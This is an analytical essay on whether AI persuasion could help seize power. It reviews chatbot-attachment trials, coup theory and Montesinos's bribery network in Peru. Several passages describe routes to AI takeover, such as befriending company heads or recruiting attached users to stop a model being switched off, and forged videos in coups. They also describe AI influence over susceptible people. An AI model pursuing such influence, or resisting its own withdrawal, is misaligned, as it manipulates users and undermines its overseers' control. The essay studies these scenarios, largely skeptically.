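*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports an OpenAI–MIT trial in which 981 people were asked to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to 28. People who used it longest ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than people who had started at the same level but used it less. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use caused these differences. Someone having a bad month may talk to ChatGPT more. Dependence was also very low for most people,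 averaging 1.45 overall on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the heaviest users' conversations were more emotional and sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness.

*A trial of relationship-seeking AI.* Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, got round the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning how hard the AI tried to befriend people. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers identified a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, called a steering vector, and added more or less of it:

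new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

The researchers' warmest and most personal setting was λ = 1. The model behaved normally at 0 and was cold and formal at −1. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like this one at λ = 0.28. The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) with people who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference |
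|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging, first session | +11 |
| Found the AI engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking AI became less appealing over the month, yet people grew sadder about parting from it. The AI had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. In a separate group who talked to the AI only once, its warmth had no clear effect on interest in AI companionship a month later, so a one-off experiment would have missed the changes seen over the month.

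Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning they became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. Random changes alone could account for much of that share, because sorting people by whether each of two ratings rose or fell creates only four groups. The comparison between conditions is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people given a relationship-seeking AI than among those given a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was about 9 points when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

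Giving the AI a memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference, which matches the weak effects of personalisation in the *Science* study. People thought the warmer models knew them better even when those models had no memory of earlier chats.

Neither trial shows whether people who are attached to a chatbot are easier for it to persuade. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by letting people bond with a chatbot for a month and then having it argue for a policy they oppose.

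### The argument for much stronger influence

An average can hide a few people who react very strongly:

average effect = (share susceptible × effect on them) + (share of others × effect on others)

Suppose a chatbot moves 1 person in 1,000 by 80 points and everyone else by 5. The average is (0.001 × 80) + (0.999 × 5) = 5.08 points, which an experiment couldn't realistically distinguish from 5. A trial that gave the chatbot to 1,000 people would also have a 37% chance of including no susceptible people. If their susceptibility only appeared after weeks of conversation, a ten-minute chat wouldn't reveal it however many people took part.

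Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. If 1% of the 1.2 million who seemed unusually attached to it would make a serious sacrifice because it asked them to, that would be 12,000 people. The 1% is invented, and the argument depends on it more than on any other number. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats cases of "AI psychosis", in which people wreck their lives over delusions developed with a chatbot, as proof that models can already gain a powerful influence over some people. It predicts that smarter models will do the same to people who are mentally well.

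The essay answers the objection that its historical examples, Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, were just lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis or help create one. Lenin and Hitler also wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which would be a strange coincidence if skill and intention made no difference. This is a fair argument against pure luck, but it draws only on people who succeeded. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, so a persuader as good as Lenin might usually fail too.

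Cults and religions show that some people will reorganise their lives around a leader or a belief. The essay acknowledges that adults are difficult to convert because they already hold competing beliefs, and that religions have grown more through births and conquest than through conversion. But it argues that an AI would have an easier time than a prophet because the AI would answer every prayer, and that the AI could start with children if adults proved too hard to convert.

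An AI might not need many followers if it won over the right ones. According to the essay, the heads of AI companies would probably be easier targets than most people, because they already believe that AI will turn out well and are fond of what they have built. One reply to the essay describes a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, befriending a handful of skilled people and getting them to work together, perhaps to improve the AI, introduce it to a politician or discredit its critics. The reply also notes that young technical professionals, the most useful recruits, seem unusually resistant to becoming attached to chatbots.

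### Charisma, circumstances and selection

Charismatic leaders depend heavily on their situation. If their main asset were a general skill at persuasion, we might expect them to repeat their success in a second country or under a different political system, but few have. They also used much more than words. Another reply to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games, neither of which a chatbot can easily supply.

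Finding people who are ready to believe something is also different from persuading people who aren't. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about 1,000 people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church, or "Moonies", near London in 1979. Roughly nine in ten never joined, and most of those who did left within a few years. Attendees were presumably more open to the church's message than the average Londoner, so its methods would have done even worse on a random sample.

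Cases of AI psychosis involve selection on a much larger scale. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many of them will be close to a crisis, and journalists hear about those for whom it goes badly. These cases are good reason to worry about such users, but they give little idea of what a chatbot could do to a particular general or minister. If 1 person in 1,000 is deeply susceptible, a given minister has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, and ministers may be less susceptible than most. A persuader who needs a specific person, rather than anyone who happens to be susceptible, therefore has to rely on skill.

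Company heads are a special case because they spend more time around AI than almost anyone and employ people who study how models manipulate users. Not all of those employees like the product. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

### Whether words could control anyone

The most extreme claim about superpersuasion is that a clever enough AI could get nearly anyone to do nearly anything. Supporters of this claim sometimes compare people to image-recognition software, which can mistake one object for another after tiny changes to a picture. But people looking for such changes can usually test thousands of pictures on the software, and they often have a copy whose inner workings they can examine to decide what to try next. A human target can remember failed attempts, tell other people about them, and walk away.

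An AI that could accurately simulate a person would avoid this problem, because it could test arguments on the simulation first. The reward model in the *Science* experiments was a crude version of this and added at most a couple of points. Better predictions would presumably add more, but text reveals only part of what determines someone's behaviour, and small errors could grow quickly over a long conversation.

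Hypnosis doesn't support the extreme claim much either, since it seems to work mainly on people who are suggestible and willing to go along with it. In "AI box" role-plays staged by enthusiasts, one person plays an AI and sometimes talks another into releasing it. These games are weak evidence because the players usually kept the conversations secret, had volunteered, knew they were talking to a human and had almost nothing to lose by giving in.

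A chatbot can convey only so much in a single conversation, but it can convey more over a long relationship. Someone who reads a chatbot's replies for an hour a day, at 250 words a minute, takes in about 5.5 million words a year. They also tell it a great deal about themselves. It therefore seems quite plausible that a chatbot could have as much influence as a close friend or a domineering partner, at least over some users. But people often resist their friends and partners, and nothing in the evidence suggests that a chatbot could control arbitrary people.

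### How people adapt

Users in Kirk and colleagues' trial partly adapted to the friendlier AI, whose advantage in engagement shrank by 62% over 20 sessions. More warmth didn't always help, since engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth setting of around λ = 0.5. People also liked the warmest version less. This suggests a limit to what friendliness alone can achieve, although the researchers weren't trying to find the most influential AI possible.

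Companies can also adapt. OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 cut the share of replies that handled emotional reliance badly by about 80%. But this defence works only if the company wants its chatbot to have less influence. An owner who wanted more influence could use the same tests and training to increase it, and OpenAI made its chatbot more sycophantic with the April 2025 update without intending to.

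Sycophancy is also poorly suited to recruiting people for a single cause. A sycophantic chatbot strengthens whatever each user already thinks, so different users may end up with different delusions. To win them all over to one cause, it would have to start disagreeing with many of them, and might lose some of the goodwill it had gained by flattering them.

The #keep4o campaign is the closest that attached users have come to acting together on an AI's behalf. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised it, and wanting a companion back is very different from obeying its orders. If OpenAI's 0.1% figure referred to its 800 million weekly users, about 800,000 people were still choosing the model each day in January 2026. Wu found #keep4o posts from fewer than 1% of that number of accounts over eight months. The protesters succeeded when OpenAI could satisfy paying customers fairly cheaply, but failed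 when it had made up its mind.

Still, they were trying to stop a company from switching off a model, which an AI seeking power would also want. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that this kind of attachment is itself a safety problem. OpenAI could ignore the protests in 2026 because it had a replacement ready and few people still used GPT-4o. Withdrawing a dangerous model would be much harder if it were still the favourite of hundreds of millions of people.

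## Military coups as contests over who is expected to win

An army officer may dislike both sides in a coup and still help one take power simply because he thinks it will win. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built his book *Seizing Power* (2014) around this observation. People who grow attached to a chatbot, by contrast, have to care about it before they will act on its behalf.

### Battles, elections and coordination games

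According to the U.S. Naval War College's staff profile *Naunihal Singh*, the book's evidence consists of 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. The interviews helped Singh reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981.

Two older views compete with Singh's. The first treats a coup as a small battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) associates this view mainly with the strategist Edward Luttwak. The second treats a coup as a violent election, in which the side with the more popular cause or the more widely shared grievances attracts the undecided. Against the first view, Singh argues that both sides avoid heavy fighting because it would ruin the country they want to rule, and that the losers usually surrender or flee. Against the second, he reports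 that most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They backed the likely winner, out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers.

Singh therefore treats coups as coordination games. Officers want to avoid the losing side, but they also worry about starting a civil war, as he explained in the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022). The Spanish Civil War grew out of a coup that neither side won outright. An officer who fears a similar war may back whichever side is ahead, even if he'd prefer the other, because that is the quickest way to end the fighting.

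Plotters therefore try to make success look settled, which Singh calls "making a fact" (Sutton 2016, a review of Singh's *Seizing Power*). They take over the main broadcaster and announce that they have already won and that the army is behind them. Commanders who believe the announcement back the plotters or stay out of the way, which makes it true. According to Orbach, Singh thinks plotters waste their time if they use the broadcast to justify their cause.

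### One officer's decision

Suppose an officer gains b by joining a coup that succeeds, loses c by joining one that fails, and loses d by staying loyal when the coup succeeds. If he stays loyal and the coup fails, nothing changes for him. Let p be his estimate of the coup's chance of success. His average result from each choice is:

joining: (p × b) − ((1 − p) × c)

staying loyal: −p × d

Joining is better when p is greater than c ÷ (b + c + d). With b = 2, c = 6 and d = 2, the threshold is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

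| Estimate of success | Result of joining | Result of staying loyal | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.0 | −1.0 | Stays loyal |
| 0.60 | −1.2 | −1.2 | Could do either |
| 0.65 | −0.8 | −1.3 | Joins |

If his estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.65, he switches sides even though his loyalties haven't changed. At 0.65 he still expects to lose out whichever side he takes, so he would presumably prefer that nobody had attempted a coup.

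The calculation can also include loyalty. If thinking the coup is wrong makes joining worse for him by an amount m, the threshold becomes (c + m) ÷ (b + c + d). With m = 2 it rises to 0.8. With m = 4 it reaches 1, and no news about who is winning could make him join. For an officer with a grievance against the government, m is negative, and m = −3 lowers the threshold to 0.3. Singh is in effect claiming that m is small for most officers compared with what they stand to gain or lose.

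Plotters can also lower the threshold with threats. If they promise to punish everyone who stays loyal, raising d from 2 to 7, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, because officers see little value in joining a junta that might purge them next. In the formula, b would fall as d rose.

### How a few decisions become many

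An officer's estimate of success depends on how many others he thinks have joined, so each decision affects the next. In a model the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten commanders have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The commander with a threshold of 0 starts the coup, another joins because one unit has moved, a third joins because two have, and eventually all ten take part. If the commander with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the coup would stop with its leader, even though the commanders' attitudes would be almost the same.

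A false report could restart the coup. If everyone believes that a second unit has joined, the two commanders who were waiting for two will move. Three units have then actually joined, which is enough for the next commander, and the rest follow. A lie of this kind only has to last until enough people have acted on it. Exposing it before those two commanders moved would leave the leader alone, but exposing it after the others had joined wouldn't stop the coup.

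Thresholds are hard to observe. The economist Timur Kuran, writing about Eastern Europe's 1989 revolutions, argued that people under repressive governments hide what they really want, so neither the rulers nor their opponents know how close the country is to revolt. Officers have a particularly good reason to hide it, since they could lose their careers or their lives by admitting that they might join a coup. This secrecy makes false reports more believable, because nobody can be sure that a given colonel hasn't changed sides. It also makes it hard for even a very clever persuader to work out which report would be enough to sway the officers.

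### Rank and success

Singh divides coups into those from the top of the army (usually led by generals), the middle (majors to colonels, who command the fighting units) and the bottom (captains and below). He found that coups from higher up succeeded more often. Overall, 238 of the 471 attempts in his data succeeded, and 197 of the 471 came from the middle or bottom.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. The study divided coup leaders by political position instead of by rank alone. Elite officers already belonged to the political leadership, for instance as defence ministers or junta members, and combat officers did not.

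| Leaders | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 29% |

Singh attributes senior officers' success to their connections and influence, which let them control what others hear and make their claim to have the army behind them more believable. Their success also seems to count against the idea that a coup is a battle, because middle-ranking officers command the fighting units directly. Sutton objects that higher rank may bring more military strength, since a general can give orders to more units than a colonel can.

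Another possibility is that people of different ranks take different risks. Capozza argues that plotters move as soon as the prize justifies the danger, so the success rate of coups reflects the plotters' risks and rewards more than the governments they attack. Suppose a plotter would gain G from success and lose L from failure. He should go ahead once his chance of success reaches L ÷ (G + L). A defence minister with a lot to lose (G = 1, L = 3) should wait for a 75% chance, while a lieutenant (G = 5, L = 2) should act at 29%. These numbers, chosen to match the table, reproduce the gap between the two groups without any role for broadcasts or other officers' expectations.

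Singh's other main statistical evidence is that past coups predict the outcome of later ones. Officers who remember a successful coup expect the next one to succeed, and expect their colleagues to think the same. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts that this effect is reliable, because officers can blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters, particularly when someone they respect leads the new attempt. The statistics fit Singh's theory but also fit several others, so the case for it depends heavily on evidence from inside particular coups.

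### Moscow, August 1991

Singh's most surprising case is the attempt by Soviet hardliners to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. The most senior military officers supported it. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed it from the parliament building in Moscow, but the junta had far more force than his defenders. The coup collapsed within three days, which is hard to explain if strength or rank decides coups.

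In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side won by spreading misinformation. It convinced the public, the army and politicians that the plotters were frail old men with no support, and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters began to believe it too, and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost certain their troops would disobey.

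Yeltsin's side only needed the people giving the orders to doubt that anyone would carry them out. It didn't have to convert those troops to democracy, or even reach most of them. This is probably the best example of expectations defeating force, although it's hard to say how much of the misinformation was false. If many soldiers would have refused to fire, the plotters gave up because they had learned the truth, and the outcome owed less to skilful persuasion.

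### Where loyalty mattered more

Orbach thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly, partly because Singh's data begin in 1950 and seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. One of Orbach's cases is the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944. That afternoon the conspirators told other officers that the whole army had joined them, and this influenced many while Hitler's fate was uncertain. But the conspirators had failed to take the radio stations, and once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of their supporters deserted. Both sides had assumed that German soldiers would never follow a coup against a living Hitler, so the claim that the whole army had joined was no longer credible.

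In February 1936, junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers killed several political and military leaders and occupied part of central Tokyo. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. The rebels and everyone else who mattered regarded his authority as divine, so nobody important could go on supporting the revolt.

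Both cases fit a mixture of the theories better than either theory alone. Loyalty raised the threshold for many officers individually, and each officer also relied on it to predict what the others would do. A German officer who privately despised Hitler still had to expect his own men to obey Hitler. Officers acted on their expectations, but these had formed over years, and one afternoon of confident telephone calls couldn't change them.

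Rabinowitz makes a similar objection to one of the Ghanaian cases. Singh argues that a coup attempt in 1967 nearly succeeded because its leaders controlled the messages and discouraged senior officers from resisting. Yet it ended when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz also thinks legitimacy may come first, since plotters can more easily get on the air and make a convincing case if people already reject the government.

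Interviews can't fully show how much beliefs matter. Singh told Democracy Paradox that he found motives very difficult to establish, even after talking to participants for about six hours each and then to people who knew them. Some convincingly blamed their coup on a president's recent abuses, but he later learned they had begun plotting years earlier. An officer who says he only wanted to avoid bloodshed may also be choosing the most respectable reason.

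### Why the message has to be public

Suppose a coup will succeed only if two commanders both join, and each has the 0.6 threshold from the earlier example. A plotter convinces each of them that the president has fled, using a private message tailored to his character. Neither knows whether the other received such a message or believed it. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will join, both stay loyal, even though both believe the president has fled.

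Now suppose the same news appears on the country's main television channel. Each commander learns it, knows the other has probably learned it too, and knows that the other is thinking the same about him. If this raises each one's estimate to 65%, both join. The broadcast might be less convincing about what had happened to the president than the private messages, but unlike them it creates common knowledge. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used this idea to explain public ceremonies and the appeal of advertising on programmes that everyone knows everyone else is watching. Singh's theory draws on Chwe's work, as Good Authority points out.

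This weakens an advantage people often expect AI to have, the ability to hold a different private conversation with each of a million people. Such conversations can prepare officers to act, but officers don't learn from them what the others will do. Singh made the same point about Twitter in an interview with On the Media, saying that it spreads information well but "privately". He thought it was too early to judge social media as a whole, since a network that reaches enough people at once starts to work like a broadcaster. A group chat whose members can see who has read each message can also create common knowledge, but only within the group.

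A public message can also end a coup. When officers tried to seize power in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and opposed them. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup.

### Turkey, July 2016

The people who tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on the night of 15 July 2016 got their statement on television, but Singh considers the attempt a textbook failure. A newscaster read the statement, which didn't name the leaders. Singh thinks a general who shows his face is more convincing, because people assume he wouldn't take that risk unless he expected to win.

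The plotters also left the private channel CNN Türk on the air. Twitter users were spreading rumours that Erdoğan was in a plane over Germany, asking for asylum, when he appeared on the channel by video call from a phone. The call showed that he was alive, free and still trying to govern, and viewers knew that soldiers and politicians across the country could be watching too. According to Singh, the plotters shut the channel down only afterwards. Rabinowitz lists CNN Türk among the outlets that soldiers took over, as evidence that controlling the media isn't enough, but on Singh's account they didn't control it when Erdoğan spoke. Her point still holds for the state broadcaster, TRT, which they also took.

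Orbach, by contrast, argues that the plotters did roughly what Singh recommends and still lost, because no single broadcast can make a coup look settled in a country with many television channels and social networks. He also thinks the crowds that surrounded the tanks mattered a great deal, although Singh's book argues that street protests seldom stop a coup. All the major opposition parties also denounced the attempt.

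The call, the crowds and the parties' statements all came within hours of each other, so nobody can say with confidence which mattered most. The case also shows how hard it is to test Singh's theory. Someone who already knows how a coup ended can always credit the broadcast for a success or find a flaw in it to explain a failure. A stricter test would have people rate the broadcasts without knowing how the coups ended, then check whether the ratings predicted success.

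### Gabon and the video that looked wrong

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and went to Morocco to recover. His government gave vague and sometimes conflicting accounts of his health. On 31 December it released a video of his New Year address, in which he moved stiffly and looked odd. Mother Jones (2019) reported that the opposition politician Bruno Ben Moubamba called it a deepfake, a video forged with software.

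A week later, at around 4 a.m. on 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the national radio station. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, read a statement announcing a "national restoration council". The soldiers called on citizens and other members of the armed forces to rise up, according to AKE Group (2019). Few people can have joined them, because the government regained control and arrested the leader that day, as DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) reported. The government also shut down the internet and broadcasting, according to CPJ's *Gabon shuts down the internet and broadcasting services following coup attempt* (2019).

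Commentators often overstate what happened by citing the case as one in which a deepfake, or the suspicion of one, nearly brought down a government. Forensic analysis hasn't shown that the video was fake, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance most probably to poor health, make-up and cosmetic surgery. The soldiers' complaint was also mainly about his condition. Ecofin Agency's *Gabon* (2019) reports that they called the address a "sorry sight" that the president's staff had orchestrated. They took the video as further evidence that he was unfit to rule, which they could have concluded even if they thought it was real. His stroke and long absence would have given them an excuse without the video.

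Still, the episode shows a weakness that exists even without forgery. The government released the video to end the speculation, but critics who already distrusted official statements saw it as another reason for doubt.

But doubting the president did not make people confident in the lieutenant. He could broadcast his message from a radio station, but few officers would have had reason to think that the army was behind someone of his rank. In August 2023 General Brice Oligui Nguema, the head of the presidential guard, quickly overthrew the same president. This fits Singh's theory, but it fits the hard-power explanation just as well, because the general commanded the soldiers who were supposed to protect Bongo.

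### When the government manipulates information

Governments also try to influence what people expect. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), by the economist Chris Edmond, models a regime that falls only if enough citizens join an uprising. In the model, citizens don't know how strong the regime is, and propaganda can make it look stronger than it is.

Suppose a regime with a true strength of 4 can make itself look like a 6. Citizens know that regimes do this, so they don't automatically believe a 6. But its true strength might be 6, and each citizen also has to guess what other people have seen and how much they trust it. Edmond (2007), a draft of the same work, shows that a regime can exploit such differences in belief to improve its chances of survival, even if every citizen is perfectly rational.

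A later version, Edmond (2011), separates the quantity of information from its reliability. Once people have enough information, giving them more helps the regime, but making it more reliable can hurt the regime. A given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same increase in quantity, in the opposite direction. If 10% more information raised the regime's chance of surviving by 1 percentage point, making information 10% more reliable would lower it by 2.

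Generative AI plausibly makes information more plentiful and less reliable. In Edmond's model, both changes would usually help the regime in power. This suggests that AI could be more useful for holding power than for taking it, but the model only partly applies to coups. In the model, only the regime manipulates information, and it faces a large population of citizens, whereas in a coup both sides can lie and a much smaller group of officers decides the result.

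### What AI could add to a coup

The most obvious use of AI would be to create false signs of support, such as a video in which the head of the army backs the plotters. By the definitions used here, this would be manipulation, and it would depend more on a convincing forgery than on skill at argument. Filling a chat with facts would help little, because an officer during a coup mostly wants to know which units have moved and whether the president is still free.

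How well this works depends on how often officers expect fakes. Suppose an officer gives a coup an even chance, then sees such a video. While convincing fakes are rare, it might appear in 80% of the coups that succeed and 10% of those that fail. His new estimate is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ ((0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1)) = 0.89

That is far above the threshold of 0.6, so he joins. Once anyone can make such a video, losing plotters will often have one too. If one appears in 60% of failed coups, his estimate rises only to 0.57, and he stays loyal. Fakes are therefore most dangerous before officers learn to expect them.

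The possibility of forgery also makes real broadcasts less convincing. Plotters could dismiss a president's genuine call as fake, and officers looking for an excuse to wait might accept that. Whom this helps depends on which side officers already expected to win. If most of them expect the coup to fail, distrusting every broadcast helps the government because it leaves them loyal. If the plotters seem to be winning, the government needs a message that people will believe, so general distrust helps the plotters. Erdoğan might have found it harder to prove he was free if viewers had been used to fake video calls, although journalists who knew him could still have vouched for the call.

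A coup usually succeeds or fails within hours or a few days, which leaves both sides little time to win anyone's trust, correct a message that backfires, or check facts. As the example with ten commanders showed, a false report can take effect before anybody exposes it. AI could produce such reports faster than people can, but the other side could use AI to answer them just as quickly.

Officers also have better sources than the public does. They know many of their colleagues personally, and armies have their own communications and procedures for confirming orders. A commander who sees a strange video of his superior can call him, send someone to his office or ask a question only the superior could answer. A cloned voice might fool the commander over the phone, but it could not fool someone who visits the office. These checks work best if the army has agreed on them in advance and officers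 know that their colleagues will wait for confirmation too.

Somebody also has to control people and places. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* found that coups from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the country's leader. This doesn't prove that capture causes success, because plotters who are strong enough to win may also find it easier to capture the leader. But Erdoğan was still free to answer a rumour that he had resigned, which a captured president can't easily do. Gabon's government switched off the channels that the soldiers might have used, and software alone can't reopen a transmitter that soldiers are guarding.

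Singh told Democracy Paradox that coups are most common in states that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, and that poorer countries and those with recent coups are also at greater risk. Long-established democracies such as the United States and well-organised autocracies such as China rarely face coups, although researchers don't know exactly why. A persuader could therefore most easily use a coup to take over a fairly weak state.

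Skill at persuasion might matter more before a coup than during it. Plotters have to approach potential allies privately, and each approach risks exposure. If each officer has a 10% chance of reporting them, they have about a 35% chance of approaching ten without being discovered. Halving the risk from each officer, by judging better whom to approach and what to say, would raise their chance of avoiding discovery to about 60%. Getting a defence minister to lead the plot could help even more, since coups led by elite officers have succeeded more than twice as often as other coups.

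## How many people must be persuaded: Peru under Montesinos and other counts

A government that wants to escape its constitution has to keep legislators, judges and broadcasters compliant for years, whereas coup plotters need other people's support for only a few hours or days. The best record of what that takes comes from Peru, where Alberto Fujimori was president from 1990 to 2000. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept him in power largely through bribery, demanding receipts and filming many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid for each of the institutions that should have restrained the government.

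### What each group cost

More than 1,600 people belonged to Montesinos's network. The figures cover 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was a third term for Fujimori.

| Group | Whom he bribed | Usual monthly payment | Rough monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | 17 of the 69 in Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 each | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | Dozens, including a majority of the Supreme Court | $5,000 to $10,000 each for senior judges | $250,000 |
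| Television | All five private broadcasters and a cable service | Up to $1.5 million per channel | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly guesswork because no payment records have been found for many of them. In Congress, Fujimori's party had won 51 of 120 seats, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos got twelve opposition members to switch parties and paid five others to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. The most expensive member, Ruby Rodríguez de Aguilar, held out for about three weeks and got $50,000 a month. Montesinos complained that her husband, a mayor, kept advising her.

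### Why television cost most

A television owner typically got about 100 times as much as a politician or judge. One reason may be that the owners were richer, though their companies were deep in debt. McMillan and Zoido think two other reasons mattered more.

If one member of Congress refused a bribe, Montesinos could try another member. But he needed every major television channel, because any owner who refused could broadcast damaging stories even if he had bought all the others. Each owner could therefore demand a high price.

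A persuader would face the same problem. Suppose Montesinos had relied only on persuasion and had a 20% chance of winning over each of the 69 opposition members, independently of the others. He would still have had about a 90% chance of getting the ten he needed. To be equally sure of winning over all six television outlets, he would have needed a 98% chance with each one.

Second, television reached nearly everybody. Citizens deciding whether to resist a government face much the same coordination problem as officers in a coup. A report on a channel that everyone watches gives them common knowledge of what the government has done. Montesinos said he didn't care about the newspaper *El Comercio*, which printed 80,000 copies, because Channel 4 reached 2 million people.

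Honest judges and politicians also depend on this publicity, since they can do little if nobody hears from them. McMillan and Zoido express the point through V, the value of control to Montesinos:

V(television and courts) > V(television alone) > 0

V(courts alone) = 0

The prices show how much Montesinos thought television mattered, which may differ from how much it really did. He also gave it time every day, by his own account meeting the owners at 12:30 to plan the evening news.

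### The channel he didn't buy

Montesinos did not bribe one cable channel, Channel N. It belonged to the family that owned *El Comercio*, who valued their reputation highly. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, so he may have thought it harmless.

On 14 September 2000, opposition politicians showed the press a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change parties. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who couldn't afford the subscription. Montesinos warned the owners of the other channels that they would fall with him, but they soon showed it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

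The tape probably wouldn't have been enough by itself. Economic growth had slowed to 1.2% a year, and blatant rigging in that May's election had set off street protests. In Ukraine, tapes released the same year captured President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents, but he stayed in office through the protests that followed.

The network's size was itself a weakness. If each of 1,600 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, there would be an 80% chance that at least one did.

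### Could persuasion have replaced the money?

Montesinos also tried to persuade the people he bribed. He talked about patriotism and friendship while he counted out the cash, and a newspaper executive who took $1 million assured Montesinos that his commitment was one of friendship. Since they were paid as well, we can't tell whether the talk made any difference.

Bribery has an advantage over persuasion, because someone filmed taking money can't back out as easily as someone who has only heard a good argument. Montesinos also paid in monthly instalments, so people always had a reason to stay loyal until the next one. He blackmailed some others with films of their sexual indiscretions.

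Persuasion might have worked on people Montesinos couldn't buy. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million. A skilled persuader might have convinced him that his reporters' stories were false or would help terrorists. Montesinos instead had the government strip Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, which barred him from owning a channel, and a friendly judge gave control to the minority shareholders. This worked, but it drew more protest than persuading Ivcher would have, including demonstrations in Lima and condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

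For most of the others, being a better persuader would only have saved money, and Montesinos had plenty. His bookkeeper said the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month in 2000, more than twice what Montesinos spent on the three groups in the table. Persuasion would be more useful to outsiders with no budget, but they would also have no secret police or judges under their control to use when persuasion failed.

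### Other routes, and how many people each one needs

| Route | Who must be persuaded | How many | How guarded they are | Once or continually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US election, 2000 | Voters in Florida | 269 switching sides (margin of 537) | Lightly, but they hear both sides | Once, by polling day |
| US election, 2020 | Voters in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin | About 21,500 switching sides (combined margins of about 43,000) | Lightly, but they hear both sides | Once, by polling day |
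| Legislature | Opposition members of Peru's Congress, 2000 | 10 of 69 | Parties, rivals and journalists watch them | Continually, for a five-year term |
| Highest court | Peru's Supreme Court judges | 3 of 5 | They must justify rulings, but many judges had no secure tenure | For each important case |
| Winning coalition | Generals, officials and party bosses, or voters | From a handful to a large share of the electorate | In a dictatorship, the ruler watches them closely | Continually |
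| Mass protest | Mostly people who already oppose the government | 3.5% of the population, by a rule of thumb | Police, censorship and fear keep them at home | Repeatedly, up to the largest protest |

The two election figures are small partly because they were calculated after the votes were counted. In 2020, polls missed the margin between the candidates by about 4 points on average. About six million people voted in Florida in 2000, so to guard against an error that large, a persuader would have needed 120,000 people to switch, not 269. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the generous figure used earlier for campaign texts, that would have taken 2.4 million conversations instead of about 5,400. The persuader would also have had to guess which state would decide the election, or run the same effort in several.

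A much smaller group can settle a disputed election. In December 2000 the US Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount by five votes to four. Persuading one justice in the majority to switch would have let the recount continue, though it might not have changed the winner.

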